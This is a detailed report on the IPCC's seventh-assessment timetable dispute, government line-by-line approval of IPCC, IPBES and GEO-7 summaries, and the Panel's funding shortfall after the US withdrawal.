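| Hangzhou, February 2025 | Approval in May, June and July 2028 | Outlines agreed, no dates |
| Lima, October 2025 | Approval in May, July and September 2028, with longer reviews | No dates; activities agreed for 2026 only |
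| Bangkok, March 2026 | How to prepare a decision for the next session | No agreement, even on the process |
| Addis Ababa, October 2026 | All three in 2028, or two of them in 2029 | Skea suspended the session |
| Online, 1–4 December 2026 | Resumption of the Addis Ababa session | Dates deferred to Singapore, March 2027 |

At Addis Ababa, eight states favoured publishing the impacts and mitigation reports in 2029: Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus. Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026) takes this list from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. China and Kenya have also pressed for a longer timetable. The European Union, most other developed countries, many Latin American states, the small island states and the Least Developed Countries group want them published in 2028.

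The division is therefore not between rich and poor countries, and some governments take intermediate positions. Zambia argued that the IPCC could meet the 2028 date if it protected countries with few staff, and Tanzania, Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo made similar arguments. Raman Sukumar, an Indian ecologist and vice-chair of the working group on impacts, wants at least the impacts report before COP33, although India's government does not.

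Both camps have blocked attempts to move forward. In Bangkok the dates were not on the provisional agenda, because Skea had seen no flexibility among governments. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) records that Saudi Arabia, India and others insisted on adding them. Supporters of 2028 objected that several small island states had stayed away, not knowing the subject would come up. A vice-chair then proposed an open task group to work on the dates between sessions. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China, Kenya and Brazil accepted this, but 11 other countries, mostly European or Latin American, refused. When Skea removed the task group from the text, its supporters opposed the new version.

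The Addis Ababa talks overran, and delegates from small and vulnerable countries had to go home. Skea suspended the plenary on 16 October so that the remaining delegates would not make decisions without them.

### The case for 2028

Supporters of a 2028 deadline argue that governments make better decisions when they have current evidence. They add that the stocktake is an important decision, that reports approved by September 2028 would arrive in time for it, and that no other source could replace those reports.

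Governments are supposed to take account of the stocktake in their next national pledges. The first one informed the climate goals for 2035 that countries were due to submit to the UN in 2025. It is harder to say how much the IPCC's reports changed the stocktake's result. Bill Hare, who heads the research organisation Climate Analytics and supports the 2028 date, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors attended the workshops and answered weak arguments from governments. Matti Goldberg, a former official at the UN climate secretariat, expects reports in 2028 to put countries under more pressure, but does not expect them to change the national interests behind each position. Both can be right, because a delegate who has to answer an agreed finding may choose different words without receiving different instructions.

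The co-chairs' timetable only weakly supports the claim that the reports would arrive in time for the stocktake. Governments began collecting information for the stocktake in November 2026, the technical assessment runs from June 2027 to June 2028, and the political phase ends at COP33. Only the physical science report would appear before the technical assessment ends, and only by a few weeks. The other two would reach negotiators in the last months of the political phase. Goldberg thinks the reports are already late for proper consideration, and expects some parties to say that they cannot absorb such long documents so quickly.

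This narrows the dispute. The 2029 proposals that Skea has described would delay the impacts and mitigation reports, but both would miss the technical phase even under the 2028 plan. The 2028 plan would allow them to be considered between July and November 2028. Under the 2029 proposals, they would still be available in 2029 to officials writing the national pledges that follow the stocktake, if those pledges again come roughly two years after it. The main loss would be at COP33, where governments would have to negotiate their collective statement without a new agreed account of impacts or of ways to cut emissions.

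Other sources could fill some of the gap. Governments used UNEP's annual reports on emissions and adaptation, updates from the International Energy Agency and material from Oxfam for the first stocktake, according to Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva. Some of these are more up to date than any IPCC report could be. But none has a summary that governments approved line by line, so a delegation can dismiss them more easily than an IPCC report. Hare fears that a gap would also let in poorer science.

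India objected on different grounds, telling the Bangkok session that even if the seventh assessment met the 2028 date, the eighth could not be ready for the third stocktake in 2033. That is probably right unless the IPCC shortens its cycles to five years. Meeting the 2028 date would not solve the general timing problem, but that is no reason to miss it in the one cycle where the dates fit. The choice between the two timetables would also make little difference in 2033, when the reports would be four or five years old either way.

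### The case for 2029

Governments that want the 2029 date argue that a tight timetable is harder for researchers and officials in poorer countries, who have fewer resources. With more time, their scientists could publish more of the research that authors assess, and their ministries could review the drafts properly. These governments also say that the IPCC should base its dates on what a sound assessment needs rather than on when another body meets.

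India says the co-chairs' plan for the seventh assessment is more compressed than either of the last two assessments, and Carbon Brief's dates for those two support this. The fifth assessment took six years from the start of the cycle to the last main report, and the sixth took six and a half. The plan allows five years and two months. Antigua and Barbuda, defending the plan, described a cycle of about six and a half years, but that figure runs to the synthesis report in 2029. The shorter time may still be enough, because the sixth cycle included three special reports and a pandemic, while the seventh has one special report.

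The claim about unequal resources is well supported. Only 35% of sixth-assessment authors came from developing countries, up from 31% for the fifth, according to a study cited by Climate Home News. For the seventh, 52% of the mitigation report's authors come from developing countries. But the officers made that change through how they chose authors, without lengthening the cycle.

It is much less clear that a later cut-off date would help. Patricia Nying'uro, Kenya's official contact for the IPCC, says the current timetable leaves developing countries too little time to do research and publish it. Extra months would let in more papers from Kenya, but also more from Germany and the United States, where researchers publish faster, so the share from poorer countries might not rise. Forty IPCC authors from developing countries wrote to governments in 2024 asking for the reports to be ready for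 the stocktake.

The argument about review time is stronger. A ministry with two climate specialists cannot easily read drafts of two long reports at once, while a richer government can assign more people. The co-chairs deliberately overlapped the first reviews of the physical science and impacts reports so that experts could compare them. This may improve the science but also make the work harder for small teams. In Lima the co-chairs lengthened the reviews and spread out the approval sessions, and further changes reduced the overlaps. Climate Analytics (2025) reports that none of these changes satisfied the opponents.

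Many of the countries with the least capacity also reject the delay that others seek on their behalf. The Least Developed Countries said in October 2026 that delaying the two reports would harm them, because the reports cover impacts, adaptation and finance. But some members of the group may still struggle with the workload, as Tanzania and Chad have asked the Panel to consider how much their officials can review.

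More funding might help these officials more than a later date would. At Addis Ababa, delegates discussed paying for two representatives from each developing country instead of one, but members did not adopt the proposal. The secretariat estimated that it could raise the cost of completing the assessment by up to a quarter, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists continue AR7 work despite deadlock*. Zambia proposed guaranteed support, briefings before plenaries, and an end to overlapping and back-to-back government reviews. The Panel had already agreed in Bangkok to continue the briefings. Spacing out the reviews is the difficult part, because the 2028 plan leaves little time for it.

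Saudi Arabia says it is improper to compress the assessment cycle to meet outside deadlines, and Russia has asked for wording that would let the IPCC work at its own pace. Independence matters most for the findings. Choosing a publication date to suit a summit does not change what authors conclude about sea levels unless it forces them to rush, in which case the objection is about time rather than independence. Under its rules, the IPCC is also supposed to coordinate its sessions with related international meetings "to the extent possible". India is right that this does not require the Panel to publish in time for the stocktake, but it clearly allows the Panel to do so. The independence argument would be stronger against a permanent promise to match every stocktake, because the negotiating calendar would then determine the length of every assessment.

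Some observers think the stated reasons hide a wish to keep the science away from the negotiations. France complained in March 2026 of attempts to slow the schedule arbitrarily. De Pryck sees clear obstruction, but also legitimate concerns about inclusion. The refusal of longer reviews in Lima is some evidence for obstruction, but it is not conclusive, because the revised dates still fell well short of what those governments had asked for, and a government's argument can be sound even if its motive is selfish.

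### The decision left for Singapore

Work on the reports has continued because members have agreed activities one year at a time. Nearly 120 of the 664 authors said in an open letter after Addis Ababa that they would keep working. Skea had warned that yearly agreements would stop working in 2027, when the rival timetables start to require author meetings and reviews at different times. He wanted a decision by the end of 2026.

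On 4 December members agreed the 2027 budget but again left the dates unsettled. La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas* quotes a French diplomatic source as saying that opponents of the 2028 dates had first proposed a partial budget, which would have limited the work. They dropped the proposal after China joined the majority on the budget, though there is no sign that China now supports the 2028 dates. Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* reports that China had backed Kenya's call for more time and resources at the climate summit in November.

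The agreement also left undecided the funding of some meetings that the main reports depend on, according to UA.News' *Климатическая группа ООН отложила финансирование ключевых встреч*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by Climate Home News. Members will discuss the funding again in Singapore in March 2027, at a plenary that also has to approve the special report on cities line by line. If they fail again and the meetings slip, the 2028 timetable could become impossible even if the Panel never rejects it. Keeping to 2028 therefore requires every government's agreement soon, and those that want 2029 can get much of what they want by withholding it.

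## Government approval of the text

When delegates go through the summary of the cities report in Singapore, a government can delay approval of a finding it dislikes, much as it can delay agreement on a date. But the scientists who wrote the summary will be on the podium and can tell delegates that a proposed change does not match the evidence.

### Approval, adoption and acceptance

The IPCC has three levels of endorsement. Approval means delegates have discussed and agreed a text line by line. Adoption means they have endorsed it section by section, roughly a page at a time. Acceptance means they have not gone through the wording but agree that the text gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of its subject.

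| Text | Level | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for policymakers of a main or special report | Approval | Governments meeting as a working group; the full Panel then accepts it and cannot change it |
| Chapters of those reports | Acceptance | Governments meeting as a working group |
| Synthesis report: summary for policymakers | Approval | Panel |
| Synthesis report: longer text | Adoption | Panel |
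| Guidelines for greenhouse gas inventories: overview chapter | Adoption | Panel |
| Guidelines for greenhouse gas inventories: other chapters | Acceptance | Panel |
| Technical papers | None | Lead authors, in consultation with the bureau |

According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), acceptance also covers the technical summary, a longer and more specialised digest of the chapters. IPBES divides its reports between approval and acceptance in the same way.

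When governments approve a summary, they certify that it is consistent with the chapters. The authors may then change the chapters only where consistency with the summary requires it, and they must list the changes in writing. A finding that delegates delete from the summary can therefore stay in the chapter, where far fewer people will read it.

### How an approval session works

Hannah Hughes's *The Politics of Approval* (2024) describes these sessions in detail, drawing on interviews and observation. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* also describes them in detail, drawing on plenaries between 2014 and 2022.

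Governments first comment on the draft summary in writing, and the authors then have about two weeks to revise it. Delegates often receive the revised version a day, or even an hour, before the session opens. The chairs time the release carefully, because governments can build up objections if they get the text early and will start the week complaining if they get it late. An in-person session takes about five days and often ends with an all-night sitting.

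Staff project the text on a screen and highlight the passage under discussion. The scientists who wrote it join the chairs on the podium, explain the evidence and answer questions. Delegates then ask for changes, and the chair presses them for exact wording. If nobody objects, the plenary accepts the sentence. If a few delegations remain unhappy, they meet the authors in a "huddle", an informal conversation at the back of the hall or in a corridor. If many remain unhappy, the chair sends the matter to a contact group, a scheduled meeting in another room. Two government delegates lead it, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Any agreed wording goes back to the plenary, where delegates can still reject it.

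When no wording satisfies everyone, delegates can record the disagreement or delete the passage. They seldom want their country named in a footnote. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi delegates did not attend a contact group and then objected to the text it had produced. They gave way when Saudi Arabia faced being the only country named in a footnote.

In practice, De Pryck finds, the Panel cannot alter a statement without the authors' consent unless it is willing to face severe criticism. This veto rests on custom and on the damage the authors could do by complaining in public, because the rules provide only that the coordinating lead authors "should be consulted" to make sure that the summary matches the report. But the authors are under pressure to compromise, especially late in the week when time is short.

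### The argument for approval

Supporters of approval make an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments that have approved a text find it hard to disown it later.
2. Authors can block any statement that the evidence does not support.
3. Approval therefore gives governments ownership of the findings without making the findings less accurate.

Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, relied on the first premise in 2009 when he told a UN summit that governments had approved the latest report and so had "full ownership of its contents". The conclusion also requires that leaving out a true finding does not make a report less accurate, a premise that supporters rarely state.

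### Whether governments stand by what they approve

Governments can decline to endorse a text they have approved. In 2018, just after the Panel approved the summary of its special report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States asked for a note in the meeting's record that approval did not mean endorsement of all the findings. At that year's climate summit, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a decision to "welcome" the report.

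Governments' behavior during approval is better evidence for the premise. In 2014 several delegations fought to remove figures on national emissions because they worried that policymakers would use them in negotiating a new climate agreement. They would have had little reason to spend three days on this if they could have ignored the result. Campaign groups have also used approved summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits. Approval therefore probably makes a finding more awkward to reject, but a government willing to bear some embarrassment can still reject it.

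Governments' ownership of the text is also uneven, because a country whose delegate never speaks has agreed to it only by not objecting. An average of 111 governments attended the sessions that approved the IPCC's synthesis reports. Most attending countries sent a single delegate, who cannot follow the plenary and a contact group at the same time. Outside the interpreters' working hours, the talks continue in English only. Hughes found that the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the interventions in the three main approval sessions of the sixth assessment.

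An active delegation may not pass its knowledge on to its country's legislators. The United Kingdom has been prominent in approval since the IPCC began, yet the survey-based study *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* found that UK legislators underestimate how soon global emissions need to peak.

### Whether authors can keep the text accurate

The most systematic evidence comes from *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016), which compared the drafts that governments received for review with the final versions of eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%.

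For the fifth assessment's summary on impacts, they also classified all 886 revisions by purpose, assigning each up to two. The summary's authors had made 598 of these before the session, after reading governments' written comments. The other 288 came during the session.

| Purpose of revision | Before the session | During the session |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
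| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| Comprehensiveness, such as adding examples | 8% | 15% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |

Many of the changes made during the approval session added examples or explained what a finding meant for policy. The figures above are inconsistent with the view that governments spend the week weakening the science.

But the study is weaker evidence about the few changes that matter most politically. Christopher Field, one of its authors, had co-chaired the working group that produced this summary, and he told Inside Climate News that the approval process was "a little jewel". His team's knowledge of the revisions helped them classify each one, but they were partly judging their own work. None of their eleven categories covers a change made to protect a government's negotiating position, so they would have had to classify such a change as something like "balance",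 "emphasis" or "degree of qualification".

The outcomes of individual disputes vary. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions, the basis of the "carbon budget", which is the total carbon dioxide the world can emit for a given level of warming. According to *Changing climate change*, a study of how that idea developed, the scientists who drafted the text had heard rumours of resistance and prepared their evidence in advance. The passage was among the last that delegates approved, but Mach and colleagues found that it grew from 145 words to 275.

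In 2007, after Chinese and Saudi objections, delegates lowered the stated certainty of a finding about climate impacts. A lead author reportedly walked out, although accounts differ. Understating confidence misreports what the experts concluded, even if the sentence isn't false. Wording changes can also shift a report's message while leaving each sentence defensible. In 2022, Saudi Arabia intervened seven times to insert "unabated" into sentences about cutting emissions, which would limit them to emissions that are not captured.

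Critics also say that approval makes the summaries hard to read. One lead author argues in *Defogging Climate Change Communication* that repeated rounds of comment encourage scientists to avoid clear statements. Some of those rounds involve other experts, so governments are only part of the cause. Mach and colleagues found that four of the eight summaries became easier to read between the government draft and the final version, using a standard score based on word and sentence length.

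### What approval leaves out

A sentence stays in the summary only if the authors can defend it and no government insists on removing it. This protects readers fairly well against false statements but does little to prevent the removal of true ones.

The largest known losses came in 2014, in the summary on cutting emissions. The draft had figures that grouped countries by region or income. Developed countries had wanted to move away from the old division between developed and developing countries, because emissions were growing quickly in some developing countries. Several developing countries with growing economies wanted to keep the division, since it put the main duty to cut emissions on richer states. A contact group met over three days without agreeing, and delegates deleted the figures and the related paragraphs. Mach and colleagues count three deleted figures, while Hughes counts four.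 The section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233.

The authors could not put the material back, so some published the missing figures in the journal *Science*, and the economist who had drafted the text on cooperation posted it on his blog. Scientists could still find the material, but it no longer had governments' agreement.

Delegates sometimes keep text on sensitive subjects. That year they approved a box on dangerous climate change in the summary on impacts, and it grew by a third, but they deleted a similar box from the synthesis report. Mach and colleagues think the outcome depends partly on how scientists chair the session. Authors can also put pressure on delegates. When delegates were close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from the same synthesis report, its authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

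Governments argue over which findings to include even when there is little doubt about their accuracy. The draft summary of the IPCC's 2023 synthesis report took its text, often word for word, from earlier IPCC reports. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) explains that delegates still went through it line by line because they had to agree which findings were most important. According to a journalist's account in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, Finland tried at that session to have the summary name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out.

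Comparing drafts with final summaries probably understates governments' influence, because it misses findings that authors never included in a draft. Authors read the written comments, learn what governments will not accept, and may drop a point before anyone has to object to it. Governments have also already shaped the outline.

Line-by-line approval gives governments some ownership of the summary and usually keeps its remaining sentences accurate. But it can also remove material on questions that governments are negotiating at the time, which are often the ones on which a minister most needs an independent account.

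### An approved summary: business and biodiversity

IPBES members approved the business assessment's summary in Manchester after small informal groups had worked on the figures, tables and hardest passages. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin lists seven points of contention:

- links between biodiversity loss, climate change and pollution;
- human rights, and the right of Indigenous Peoples and local communities to give or refuse consent to projects that affect them;
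- figures on environmentally harmful public and private finance, broken down by sector;
- the effect of trade-distorting subsidies on developing countries;
- how far businesses' responsibility for their effects on nature is a matter for society to decide;
- the sharing of benefits from genetic resources, including genetic data held in digital form;
- citizen science, in which members of the public help to collect data.

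Apart from citizen science, governments also negotiate most of these subjects elsewhere, in trade talks or under the biodiversity treaties. The dispute over finance resembles the IPCC's dispute over country groups, because some governments wanted to show how much harmful finance went to particular sectors and others strongly opposed it. Everyone could accept a more general message that businesses work in conditions unfavourable to a sustainable future, and that the remedies go beyond any one sector. De Pryck notes the same tendency at the IPCC, where approved language often avoids implicating particular actors or sectors.

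At members' repeated request, the summary also mentions alternatives to conventional economic growth, including the circular economy and "degrowth", a deliberate reduction in production and consumption. It kept the message that all businesses have a responsibility to address their impacts. The head of the IPBES secretariat said that governments had made the summary much better, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo called it "almost perfect".

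The report was largely about methods of measurement, which made it easier to approve, as many delegates had hoped. It was also the only report on the agenda. At the previous plenary, in Windhoek, delegates had worked on two reports at once, and participants found that meeting exceptionally difficult.

### A failed summary: the seventh Global Environment Outlook

UNEP's seventh Global Environment Outlook came out in December 2025 without an approved summary for policymakers, a first for the series. Governments had two chances to comment on drafts of the summary, according to UNEP's *An Ambitious Roadmap to a Green and Prosperous Future*. They then met in Nairobi for five days in late October but did not reach the consensus needed to approve it.

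AFP's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report* (2025), which draws on minutes of the meeting, reports that Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels, while other countries objected to language on gender, conflict and harmful subsidies. An article on Witness Radio also lists Iran, Russia, Turkey and Argentina among the objectors, and plastics and eating less meat among the disputed subjects. The United Kingdom, speaking for 28 countries, complained of "diversion attempts".

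Robert Watson, who co-chaired the report and has led both the IPCC and IPBES, said that a few countries had "hijacked the process". *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report* (The Energy Mix, 2026) quotes his account that the United States stayed away until the end, then joined by teleconference to say it could not agree with most of the report. UNEP's Inger Andersen defended governments' right to disagree but hoped the outcome would not set a precedent.

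Power Shift Africa's *EXPOSED* reports that the GEO-7 authors refused to weaken their findings. UNEP published the full report together with its *Global Environment Outlook 7 Executive Summary* (2025), which governments had not approved. Objectors in Nairobi could block approval of the summary but could not make the authors sign a text they did not believe.

It is harder to tell how much harm the missing approval did. When the UN Environment Assembly met that December, governments could not agree how to refer to the report and left it out of their decision on UNEP's strategy. But ministers welcomed its launch in their declaration, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025). Four governments opposed welcoming the 1.5°C report even though it had an approved summary. The governments that blocked the Outlook's summary would probably have resisted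 a reference to the report anyway.

Delegates raised different kinds of objection at the two sessions. In Manchester they disputed particular passages, which the authors could reword or make more general. At the other session, rewording could not have satisfied a government that rejected most of the report. Membership may also have mattered, since the United States was already withdrawing from IPBES.

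### Alternatives to approval

Under expert sign-off, the authors publish their own summary and governments have no formal say. The ozone panels and the UN panel on AI already work this way. This approach protects sensitive findings and avoids a week of negotiation. But governments can more easily dismiss the result, and officials no longer ask the authors the kind of questions that led to many of the useful additions in the impacts summary.

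A second option is to let governments comment without giving them a veto. IPCC technical papers, for example, go through two rounds of government comment before the lead authors settle the text. A footnote can record views that the paper does not otherwise reflect. The papers may use only material from existing IPCC reports, so the procedure has not been used for an entirely new assessment.

Mach and colleagues' figures give some support to letting governments comment without a veto. Authors made two-thirds of the revisions to the impacts summary in response to written comments, before any delegate could block a sentence. However, they may have taken those comments more seriously because they knew a session was coming. Without a veto, the assessment body could also no longer claim that every government agreed, and a government whose comments the authors rejected could say it had been treated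 unfairly.

De Pryck cites proposals by Mike Hulme, David Victor and others to keep approval but move the most political questions to separate processes, free of governmental influence. This would leave negotiators without a jointly agreed text on the subjects where they disagree most. A smaller step would be to give more prominence to the chapters and technical summaries, where governments have had less chance to soften the language.

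The IPCC could also record dissent more often instead of deleting the disputed passage. Its rules already allow this, and the Madrid episode suggests that governments would drop some objections if they had to be named. The summary would keep the finding and show which governments disputed it, though it would no longer appear unanimous. This works best when one or two countries object to a few sentences. It would have done little for the Global Environment Outlook, because the United States would have needed footnotes recording its dissent from most of the summary.

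## Who pays, and for what

Delegates who cannot afford to travel have little say in line-by-line approval. The IPCC's trust fund pays for many of them to attend, but since 2024 the Panel has spent more from the fund than donors have paid in. IPBES has a similar gap. These bodies also rely on non-cash resources, so their accounts understate what they cost.

### Four kinds of support

Assessment bodies depend on cash and on in-kind contributions, meaning support given as staff, premises, meetings or labour. In-kind contributions include posts and premises from host organisations, technical support units that governments or institutions help to pay for, and experts' unpaid time. The IPCC details below come from the secretariat's budget paper for the Lima plenary (IPCC, 2025). The IPBES details come from the platform's external review, *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030*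 (Stott, Tshidada and colleagues, 2025).

| Support | IPCC | IPBES |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Voluntary contributions, in 2024 from 26 countries, the European Union and two UN bodies | Voluntary contributions, regularly from about 20 members |
| Posts and premises | WMO pays the secretary and provides offices; UNEP pays the deputy secretary | Germany supports the secretariat in Bonn |
| Technical support units | Host governments pay, some with help from other governments | The trust fund and partner institutions each pay about half |
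| Unpaid time | Authors, reviewers and bureau members | Authors and other experts |

In 2026 WMO stopped providing CHF 300,000 of administrative services free of charge, and the IPCC now pays for them from its trust fund. Some of the money governments send through the fund is for a particular purpose. The revised 2025 budget included about CHF 900,000 from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States that the IPCC could spend only on a support unit in Malaysia.

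Eight governments hosted support units for the IPCC's seventh assessment in the first half of 2025. China and France supported the working group on physical science, the Netherlands and Singapore the one on impacts, and Malaysia and the United States the one on mitigation. Japan and Pakistan supported the task force on greenhouse gas inventories. Most of the spending on these units does not appear in the IPCC's accounts. Japan's does, because Japan sends the money through the IPCC trust fund, just under CHF 1 million in 2024.

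Experts' time is harder to value. IPCC authors volunteer "hundreds of hours", according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. IPBES asks lead authors for 15% of their working time. If the 664 people who write the IPCC's main reports gave the same share, they would do the work of about 100 full-time staff. At an assumed cost of CHF 100,000 a year each, that would be worth about CHF 10 million a year, more than the IPCC's trust fund spent in total in 2025. This rough estimate depends heavily on the assumed salary and leaves out reviewers, bureau members and government delegates.

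Universities and research institutes pay for authors' time if they let staff work on assessments during office hours. Otherwise, authors do the work on evenings and weekends. A scientist whose employer can't spare them may therefore have to turn down the role, even if the trust fund would pay for their flights.

### What the trust fund buys

The IPCC budgets CHF 4,000 for each journey. A four-day plenary involves 120 journeys, which cost CHF 480,000. Running the meeting costs another CHF 70,000 a day, for a total of CHF 760,000. A meeting of the lead authors on impacts, with 130 journeys, costs about CHF 608,000. The fund pays for travel by people from developing countries and from "economies in transition", mostly former communist states. Delegates and authors from richer countries need other funding.

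The secretariat proposed a budget of CHF 12.1 million for 2026:

| Category | CHF million |
|---|---|
| Meetings of authors and other experts | 4.8 |
| Secretariat | 3.2 |
| Plenaries, bureau sessions and other governing meetings | 2.0 |
| Editing, software, data, communication and other costs | 2.0 |

These plans implied nearly 1,370 subsidised journeys costing about CHF 5.5 million, or 45% of the total. The secretariat says that most of the fund supports participation by developing countries and economies in transition. For 2026, that is true only if the cost of running the meetings is included, which raises the share to 57%.

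Travel is also easier to cut than salaries. If money runs short, a poor country may lose its only delegate to a plenary, while a rich one can still send five people. Mohd Yunus, an Indonesian researcher writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that participation from less wealthy countries falls first when the fund shrinks.

### The IPCC's income and the loss of American money

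In 2025 the IPCC received CHF 3.8 million in contributions and spent CHF 6.9 million, according to provisional figures in a fundraising paper from the IPCC secretariat (2026). Its cash fell from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million over the year. Contributions were the lowest since at least 2010, although those in 2012 and 2020 were only slightly higher, at about CHF 4.1 million each.

The United States has been by far the largest donor to the IPCC. Between 1989 and June 2025 it gave CHF 53.4 million, or 30% of the CHF 177.2 million that the IPCC recorded. Its share was 27% in 2024. It gave nothing in 2025, and in January 2026 the government announced that it was withdrawing from the IPCC.

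The table gives contributions in millions of Swiss francs, rounded.

| Year | United States | All other donors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 2017 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 2022 | 1.4 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| 2024 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| 2025 | 0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The United States also gave nothing in 2017, during Donald Trump's first term. Other donors nearly doubled their contributions that year and more than made up the difference. In 2018 France pledged a further CHF 4.7 million over four years. In 2025 the other donors together gave about as much as in 2024, so they did not replace the American money.

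The United States accounts for only about a quarter of the CHF 5 million fall in the IPCC's annual income between 2023 and 2025. Most of the larger fall, in 2024, came from the European Union, whose recorded contribution dropped from CHF 3.1 million to about CHF 40,000, while the United States gave slightly more than the year before. The Lowy Institute article calls the loss of American funding the "clear proximate cause" of the shortage. That fits only the smaller fall in 2025, which was almost exactly the size of the American contribution. These yearly figures need some caution because the IPCC records some pledges in full in the year a donor makes them, so a single year's recorded income can be much higher or lower than the cash received.

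Estimates of the American funding gap also vary. Inside Climate News puts it at $2 million a year, and the Lowy Institute article gives an average contribution of $1.7 million under President Biden. The IPCC's own table lists US contributions of CHF 1.3–1.4 million a year for 2021 to 2024. None of these figures includes US in-kind support. In the first half of 2025, the secretariat still listed the United States as a host of the mitigation group's support unit and of the centre that distributes climate data.

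Few other countries have paid much. About two-thirds of the IPCC's members have never contributed, based on the 62 contributing countries listed in the IPCC's table. The Lowy Institute article's figure of more than 80% is too high. Many of the 62 gave very little. Saudi Arabia's contributions since 1989 come to CHF 16,500, about the price of four journeys. India and Brazil do not appear in the table. China has given CHF 285,000 in cash, though it also hosts a support unit and hosted the plenary in Hangzhou.

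### When the cash runs out

The secretariat has projected the IPCC's closing balance for each year in millions of Swiss francs, assuming that contributions stay at the 2025 level and the IPCC carries out its work as planned. Each closing balance is the opening balance plus contributions minus spending.

| Year | Cash at start | Contributions | Spending | Cash at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 14.7 | 3.8 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
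| 2027 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 9.8 | 3.7 |
| 2028 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| 2029 | −0.1 | 3.8 | 6.7 | −3.0 |

Spending exceeds contributions in every year, by CHF 17.7 million in total, and the IPCC has only CHF 14.7 million to cover the difference. The cash runs out at the end of 2028, so the Panel could not finish the cycle, whose synthesis report is not due until late 2029. The secretariat wants to keep CHF 5 million to pay for an orderly closure if one is ever needed, and the balance would fall below that in the second half of 2027.

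If the United States resumed giving CHF 1.4 million a year from 2026, the IPCC's cash would last through 2029, with about CHF 2.6 million left. The IPCC therefore needs the American money to afford the current assessment cycle, and even then would have barely enough. It would still spend more than it received, and would start its eighth assessment with almost no savings.

Jim Skea has described the Panel's finances in less worrying terms than his secretariat's paper does. In the spring of 2026 he told Inside Climate News that the Panel should have enough money to finish its planned reports, with risks in some "worst-case" scenarios. The scenario in the table is hardly a worst case, since it assumes only that donors keep giving what they gave in 2025 and that work goes ahead as planned.

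A better reason for his confidence is that the IPCC tends to spend less than its budget. The projection already assumes that spending will be between 21% and 27% below the budgets for 2026 to 2028. In 2025 the Panel spent about a third less than its revised budget. If it did so again in each of the next three years, it would have about CHF 3 million left at the end of 2028, which together with that year's contributions would just cover 2029. However, some of the underspending may come from work that the Panel has only postponed and will still have to pay for.

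The IPCC had also received a larger share of its annual budget by June 2026 than by the end of June 2025. Its deputy secretary, Ermira Fida, told a climate meeting in Bonn in June 2026 that the Panel had received only 19% of its approved budget for the year, according to PINA, a Pacific news organisation. This was about CHF 2.3 million if the approved budget was close to the CHF 12.1 million that the secretariat had proposed. At the end of June 2025 the IPCC had received CHF 1.2 million, or 11% of that year's budget. The increase may only mean that donors paid earlier in 2026, but the widely reported 19% figure is not evidence of a further collapse in contributions. The IPCC still needed about CHF 6.5 million in the second half of the year to cover its expected spending without drawing on savings.

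### What the cuts would save and what they would end

The secretariat also costed two packages of cuts, most of which would begin in 2027. It presented them as scenarios and asked governments to take note of them, not adopt them. Amounts are again in millions of Swiss francs.

| | Work as planned | Significant cuts | Severe cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, 2026–2029 | 32.9 | 26.2 | 17.4 |
| Saving | – | 6.7 | 15.5 |
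| Cash at end of 2029, with contributions of 3.8 a year | −3.0 | 3.7 | 12.5 |
| Contributions needed each year to finish with 5.0 in reserve | 5.8 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Meetings | In person | Online, except plenaries, the fourth lead author meeting for each main and methodology report, one bureau session a year and two synthesis report meetings | All online |
| Editing and translation into five languages | Full reports | Summaries and glossaries only | None |
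| Support for greenhouse gas inventory software and data | Continues | Halved | Ends |
| Travel to outreach events | Continues | Cut by 50–70% | Ends |

Under the significant cuts, plenaries would stay in person, but the lead authors of each main and methodology report would meet in person only for their fourth meeting. Their other meetings from 2027 would move online, along with every workshop and expert meeting. Anyone who wanted a full chapter in Arabic or Chinese would need someone other than the Panel to translate it. The Panel would reach the end of 2029 with CHF 3.7 million, which is less than the reserve it wants but enough to complete the cycle.

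The severe cuts would reduce spending to about CHF 3 million a year, slightly less than the budget for the secretariat alone, so the trust fund would pay for almost nothing else. Developing countries would lose the travel support that takes up most of the meetings budget, and governments would have to negotiate summaries entirely online. The Panel did this during the pandemic, but the huddles that settle many disputes would have to take place by video, in the middle of the night for some delegates. The IPCC would also stop translating its reports, including the summaries meant for ministers.

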